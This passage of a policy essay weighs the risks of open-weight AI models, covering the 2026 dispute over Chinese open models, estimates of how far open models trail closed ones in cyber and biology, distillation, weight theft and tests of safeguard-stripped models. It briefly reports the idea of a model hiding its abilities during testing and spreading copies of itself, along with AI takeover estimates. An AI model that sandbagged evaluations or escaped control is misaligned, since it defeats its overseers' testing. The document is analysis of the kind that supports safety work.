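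This counts in favour of open weights only if publishing them reduces the advantage of whoever is ahead, and it may do so only partly. A government or company can keep a better model secret while everyone else uses published ones. Even if everyone had the same weights, an organisation with 100,000 chips could run far more copies than one renting eight.

Davidson and colleagues propose, among other measures, giving several independent institutions access to powerful systems and auditing those systems for secret loyalties. Neither measure requires anyone to publish weights. A parliament, a court and an outside auditor could all have access to a model that the public could not download. The argument from concentrated power therefore supports dividing control of AI more strongly than it supports open release, though open release is harder for a future government to reverse.

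### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

The dispute over who gains more from open models became very public in July 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table".

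On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft coordinated it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

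The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams with access to a model will find more of its faults than its developer would alone. They also say that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

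This reasoning works best for software, where a company that finds a flaw first can send the same fix to millions of machines at little cost. But owners still have to install it, and attackers can target those who are slow to do so. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, where defence works very differently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reply on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

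His example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people, and a model can directly speed up only some of that work. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that defences for infrastructure may keep up with new weapons, but human bodies remain vulnerable and can't be redesigned.

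Some biological defences are faster than vaccines. Greenblatt thinks that much stricter screening of DNA orders, including checks on customers' identities, could eliminate most of the risk from models that only help amateurs. He doesn't expect this to hold once models can help invent new weapons. Companies that sell DNA can introduce screening without access to any model's weights, so screening is a reason for more optimism about defence but little evidence that defence requires open release.

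The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes giving defenders access to a new open model, perhaps through an API, for a fixed period before its developer publishes the weights. The delay would apply if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw privately so that the software's maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. A delay should help with software flaws, but a few months would not be enough to prepare a vaccine for an unknown virus.

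### Amodei's ranking and the interests behind the dispute

Amodei most fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He ranks misuse for cyber and biological attacks second, together with serious alignment problems, in which models pursue the wrong goals. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of this second risk than closed ones.

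He considers it "irrelevant" to his first concern whether a model's weights are open. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't stop that, and it wouldn't do much about misuse either, because it is unlikely to apply to terrorists.

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would address misuse directly, but they would have to be global to be effective, and that would require China's agreement. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten China too.

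Calling open release "irrelevant" is fair for a government that can train its own leading models, but too strong for weaker states. CSET lists America's adversaries among those who can exploit open models, and a commenter on Greenblatt's post cited North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model but might be able to fine-tune one for weapons work. The Effective Altruism Forum post treats North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions as a more central risk than terrorism. So open release could add to the danger from states even if it makes little difference to China.

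Amodei's ranking also leaves out some of those who might abuse exclusive AI. In his July reply, he considers only authoritarian governments, whereas Davidson and colleagues also worry about companies and leaders in democracies. An American company's lead is less reassuring to someone who shares their concern.

The companies on both sides have money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which build services on other developers' models, benefit from lower prices and more control. OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. An analyst at Morningstar expects Nvidia's own cheap open models to help it sell chips while putting pressure on Anthropic's prices.

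Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and cheaper open ones could take its customers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

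These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which side is right. Opposing a ban goes against Anthropic's apparent commercial interest. Compulsory testing might not go against it, because open-weight developers would find it harder to pass a test that accounted for users removing the safeguards. Alexander also finds Anthropic's position ambiguous. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

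Views can differ within a company. OpenAI signed the letter, but its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### Misuse deaths and the risk of losing control

Greenblatt's position is unusual because he expects open release to kill many people and still thinks it might do more good than harm. If developers openly released models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, he would expect about 100,000 more deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. But he worries more about AI takeover, in which much more powerful systems escape human control, and he puts the chance of that at roughly 30%.

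Open weights could reduce this larger risk by letting researchers outside the AI companies fine-tune a model however they like, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. The public and governments would also see more clearly what AI can do, and might take the danger more seriously.

On Greenblatt's figures, a small improvement could outweigh a large number of misuse deaths. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. If open models reduced that number by one part in a thousand, they would save 1.6 million lives, as many as he expects misuse to kill in 16 years. His conclusion depends on the size of the reduction, for which he gives no figure. If it were one part in a million, open models would save 1,600 lives, far fewer than the 100,000 he expects misuse to kill each year.

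Greenblatt therefore wouldn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against them. He would also regard a release as an aggressive act by a company unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. Otherwise, the people who might die in a pandemic would have had no say.

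Several commenters doubted the benefits of open weights. One had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models and keep large ones closed, and researchers would still get most of the benefit. Developers would also lose less by leaving virology out of a small model's training data, because customers who want that knowledge tend to use large models anyway. The reply was that researchers already used a 70-billion-parameter model and would probably move to larger ones as the tools improved.

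Greenblatt concedes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access may be the best answer to his argument, since it would allow much of the same research without giving terrorists the weights. But it depends on companies allowing research that might embarrass them.

Other commenters thought open release could make loss of control more likely. One suggested that pandemics seem to make societies worse at reasoning, so a wave of bioterrorism might damage governments' judgement just when they needed it to manage AI. Another feared that a model could hide its abilities during testing, then spread copies of itself once its developer published the weights. The Effective Altruism Forum post accepts that rogue AI is a real concern but doubts that it would gain much power by spreading across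 the internet. Its author worries more about AI systems deployed inside influential institutions.

Greenblatt expected his conclusion to change as models improved. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, he says open release will probably be bad once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also expects much higher biological risks once models can speed up weapons research. He wrote this in June 2025, a year before Kimi K3, so anyone applying his argument to the strongest open models of late 2026 would first have to show that those models are still below these capability levels.

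### Where the disagreements enter the formula

Expected harm is the number of actors who try to cause harm (*N*) multiplied by the chance that each succeeds (*p*) and the harm if one does (*D*). Some of these disagreements are about a term in this formula, and others are about factors it leaves out.

| Disagreement | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|
| How many people would attempt mass killing if a model could help them | *N* for individuals and small groups |
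| Whether an early attack would inspire imitators | *N* in later years |
| Whether open models help attackers more than defenders | *p* if defenders stop attacks, *D* if they limit the damage |
| Whether open weights help weaker states to build weapons | *p* and *D* for those states |
| Whether governments would act after a small attack | Left out of a one-year estimate, because it affects which models developers release later |
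| Whether openness makes AI takeover less likely | Left out, because the formula covers deliberate misuse |
| Whether openness prevents a lasting loss of political freedom | Left out, because *D* counts deaths |

An analyst could account for political freedom by treating its loss as equivalent to a number of deaths. In the earlier example, a release added 95,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose it also reduced the yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship by 1 in 10,000. An analyst who considered such a dictatorship as bad as a billion deaths would value that reduction at 100,000 deaths prevented a year, slightly more than the release caused. One who considered it as bad as 100 million deaths would value the reduction at only 10,000, and would want the model kept closed. If the weights helped a repressive government more than its opponents, the release would make dictatorship more likely,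 which would add to its harm.

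## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Defenders get some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, because closed models can usually do it first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, describes this lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

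Anthropic used this time deliberately with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it announced in April 2026. The company described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) entirely on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building exploits, so the head start lasted five months at most. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, so their comparison needs checking against independent tests.

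### How analysts measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and cover many kinds of task. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

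By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag at release is the time defenders had before that level of ability became public, and the later figure shows how dated the best open model has become. Closed models had improved in the meantime, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 368 against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337.

The lag at release varies widely. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026. Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even a completely effective ban on Chinese models would have set the open frontier back by only about that much.

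These figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, but defenders gain extra time only if the companies share those models with them.

The lag also depends on the hardware an attacker has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. Someone who can't afford to rent data-centre chips may therefore have to wait several months longer than someone who can.

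The distance between open-weight and closed models can be measured in time or in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured both for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A sudden improvement in closed models widens the gap in ability at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

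### The British tests of July 2026

UK AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It first used 70 narrow cyber tasks, such as breaking into websites or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

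GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. V4-Pro's lag may have been longer, since Anthropic co-founder Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

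The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

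UK AISI combined the results of the two tests and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also much cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On individual tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

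The simulated networks had no human defenders or security software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company. UK AISI also gives the network results less weight than those from the 70 tasks because it has fewer networks. When a model stalls, testers can't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

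A more important limitation is that these comparisons used closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. UK AISI's results could not show how quickly open models would match those gains.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's institute, supports the shorter of the British figures. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. It judged GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber abilities and six months behind overall.

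### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later that month, before its weights were public, and found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited to gain full code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

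Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

The 41 flaws come from ExploitBench, a set of real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most severe result is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, but scored 32% overall by reaching earlier stages, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

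The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most each model could do. The publicly available versions have those safeguards on. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help a member of the public could get from each one. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters may be better off with Kimi K3, even though it is less capable at hacking.

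### Estimates since the summer

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index but trails closed models by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Counted from August, that lag would put it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview suggests a shorter lag. Both estimates could be right, since Fasano and colleagues looked mainly at exploits, while an index combines several tests. They also cite a September assessment in which CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

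The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

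Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap in general ability. When it appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on one of its scales, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Lee and Barry published their cyber estimate before Moonshot AI released the weights, so the cyber lag may now be shorter. The general score can't confirm this, because a model can be weaker at cyber tasks than at others.

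### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. One of the widest ranges comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* (2026) | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* (2026) | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
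| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

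Part of the difference comes from whether the tests are public or private. A developer can train a model to do well on a public test, and the questions can also get into the training data by accident. Clark suspects that Moonshot AI tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks, because the model seemed brittle outside them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below that of the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test.

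Some tests are also too easy to separate the models. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Mythos Preview at 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. An average that includes many easy tests will make open models look closer to closed ones than they are on hard tasks.

Remembering code from training can also inflate a model's test scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Pogorelec. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is hard to predict.

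The British estimate of 4 to 7 months compares open models with closed ones from before the April jump, whereas the joint test compared Kimi K3 with models from after it. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 is what one would expect if open models needed extra time to catch up after the jump, though it comes from different tests.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking in general. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December 2026 is about three. In cyber, however, UK AISI found that the lag clearly narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Older US results also suggest that open models used to be further behind at hacking. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking almost matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% to 89.8%), but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

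In 2026, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and people planning defences should prepare for the shorter end of that range. An attacker only needs an open model that is good enough at a single harmful task, even if it lags behind closed models at others.

### The lag in biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking that the answers were correct. Its results therefore can't show how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models in biology.

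A lag of a few months may matter less in biology, because leading models passed some important levels in 2024. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions early that year. Late that year, models began to write workable protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments. An open-weight model a year behind would have reached both levels by the end of 2025.

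If those abilities are enough to help someone make a weapon, there is no time left to prepare. If the danger comes from abilities that closed models have only just gained or don't have yet, there is some time left, but not enough to develop a vaccine.

### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation shortens the lag by letting other developers copy some of a closed model's abilities. They train their own model on the closed model's answers, which they can collect with ordinary customer access. The company that runs the closed model can ban accounts it suspects, but it can't take back answers they have already collected.

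The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on certain benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. He cited the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

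A strong Chinese model does not by itself show that distillation works well, because its developer may have found the improvements independently. The more distillation contributes to open models' progress, the more stopping it would lengthen their lag and give defenders time.

Distillation also means that a closed release can add to the risk from open models. In the invented example from earlier, an open-weight model added 90,000 expected deaths a year through 100 small groups. If answers from a closed model helped a developer finish that open model two months sooner, the closed release would have contributed 15,000 expected deaths, which would not appear in a count of harm done with the closed model itself.

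A company can reduce this risk by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because fewer people can then copy the model's answers. But restricting access also means fewer defenders can use the model.

Stealing the weights would be worse, because it would give the thief all of the model's capabilities with no lag. The thief could also take a model the company had judged too dangerous to release. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states.

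A government that stole a closed model would have good reason to hide the theft, so the lack of confirmed cases up to December 2025 is weak evidence that none has happened. Such a theft would eliminate that government's lag behind closed models without changing the public's. A criminal or a disgruntled employee might instead post the files online, and the model would then be as impossible to recall as any open-weight release.

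Many proposals for AI safety assume that a few companies control the most capable models, so governments can act through them. Clark argues that models like Kimi K3 undermine this assumption. In June, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreeing with the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers. That claim was a little early, since the joint test in July still found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had made it more convincing. A company that keeps a model closed can delay the spread of its abilities by some months but can't count on preventing it.

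### How defenders and attackers use the time

The lag only indicates when an ability becomes available in open-weight models. The first serious attack using it could come years later, or never.

We also can't tell from the lag whether defenders have used their head start well, since someone still has to fix the flaws they found with Mythos Preview.

Security fixes can temporarily help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of their fixes before the finished update reaches users, and anyone who reads that code can learn where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

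The lead that closed models hold does not always help defenders. After a recent breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face tried to use the leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Investigators in that position don't benefit from a better closed model unless the company that runs it has approved their access beforehand.

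## Pre-release tests of modified models and safeguards

Most of the scores used to estimate the lag come from models as their developers released them. But attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and they may also be able to train it to do better at a harmful task. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore has to judge what it could do after someone has altered it.

OpenAI tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The version it planned to release scored 0% because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had altered scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. Testing only the release version would not have shown that the model could answer the questions.

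A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and only some tests can reveal this. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from an American company that publishes open-weight models, distinguishes abilities that are "genuinely absent" from those that are "merely suppressed". UK AISI notes that auditors who can only send questions and read answers can't assess the risks from modifying a model, and recommends giving them full access to it. Tse and colleagues add that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Tests of unaltered models are therefore least informative for the largest open releases.

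The developer of a closed model can reasonably test it together with its filters and monitoring, because that is what customers will use. The developer would learn little from such a test about the danger if somebody stole the weights.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025, was an attempt to find the most harm an attacker could do with the model. The researchers assumed that attackers had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Such attackers would have far more money than nearly all the European terrorists in Zhang's sample.

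OpenAI trained three altered versions of the model and released none of them. It trained the first to stop refusing requests, which cut the refusal rate to almost zero without any real loss of general ability. It trained the second to be as capable as possible at biology relevant to weapons, with access to web search, and the third to break into computer systems.

OpenAI compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading the safeguards. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main tests.

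| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
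| Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% is the score experts would get if they always gave their most common answer, whereas 36.4% is the level that the best fifth of 12 scientists with PhDs reached. For the last test, which was new, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that couldn't be found online, then introduced mistakes for the models to diagnose.

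SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The study puts a near-final version of gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical know-how. Zhang reports gpt-oss as 1.2 points behind, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, also puts o3 ahead.

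The cyber training achieved much less. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints.

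The original model had never refused in the cyber tests, so removing refusals couldn't improve its scores. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

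OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered models did not reach "High", the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Whether the added harm was limited

There were two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. First, the altered model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. Second, existing open models scored about as well, so releasing one more would make little difference. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

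Outsiders can't fully check the first step, because OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods and noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, so the remaining test, on errors in published protocols, seemed especially important to the verdict. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

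OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the recommendations METR considered most urgent.

CFG, a European think tank, says in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that OpenAI made its decision to publish the weights "without external oversight". That is a fair description of the decision but too strong for the testing, which METR reviewed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

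METR also wasn't asked about better-resourced groups. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which other people could then misuse. The study's attackers would not include such a company, even though its retraining might improve the model's abilities more than theirs would.

The second step depends on which open models already exist, a kind of baseline that CFG calls a "moving target". OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the tests. It concluded that these newer models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly push the open frontier forward. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have appeared to add more risk.

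In OpenAI's comparison, the researchers altered only their own model and gave it web search, while they tested the three open rivals unaltered and without search. Attackers could presumably have improved those models too, so the study probably underestimates what was already available, which makes its conclusion more convincing.

Models with equal scores can still pose different levels of danger, because some are much easier to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Someone who couldn't have run Kimi K2 might have gained a good deal from gpt-oss, even if the two models were equally capable in biology. The study lists ease of use among the factors its scores don't measure.

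It also mentions false answers, which might make gpt-oss less useful to an attacker. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of one set of factual questions incorrectly. A novice might not notice such mistakes and could waste weeks in a laboratory because of them. Web search should reduce the problem, though, and OpenAI assumed attackers would have it.

In August 2025, the conclusion was reasonable about the model's abilities but less certain about how many people could use them. It doesn't apply to the open models of late 2026. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of that February, so the strongest open models would no longer pass a test that required them to be weaker than o3.

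According to the study, open models were likely to become more dangerous. It advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and said that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology the month before. If open models follow closed ones by several months to a year, other developers would have faced the same decision about similarly capable models during 2026. CFG reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models similar in ability to gpt-oss within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

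### Refusals in unaltered models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, five months after gpt-oss. Independent evaluators found that its dual-use abilities (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) were similar to those of leading closed models, but that it refused fewer dangerous requests. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model it already considered safe enough. Moonshot could not argue the same from this evaluation, because the evaluators compared Kimi K2.5 with the leading closed models of its time.

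The low refusal rate matters more for somebody who downloads the model or uses it through a website and asks for help than for a team that can alter the model. Refusals wouldn't have stopped that team for long.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, looked at this second kind of user in 2026. The pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test was a single written request, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has catalogued.

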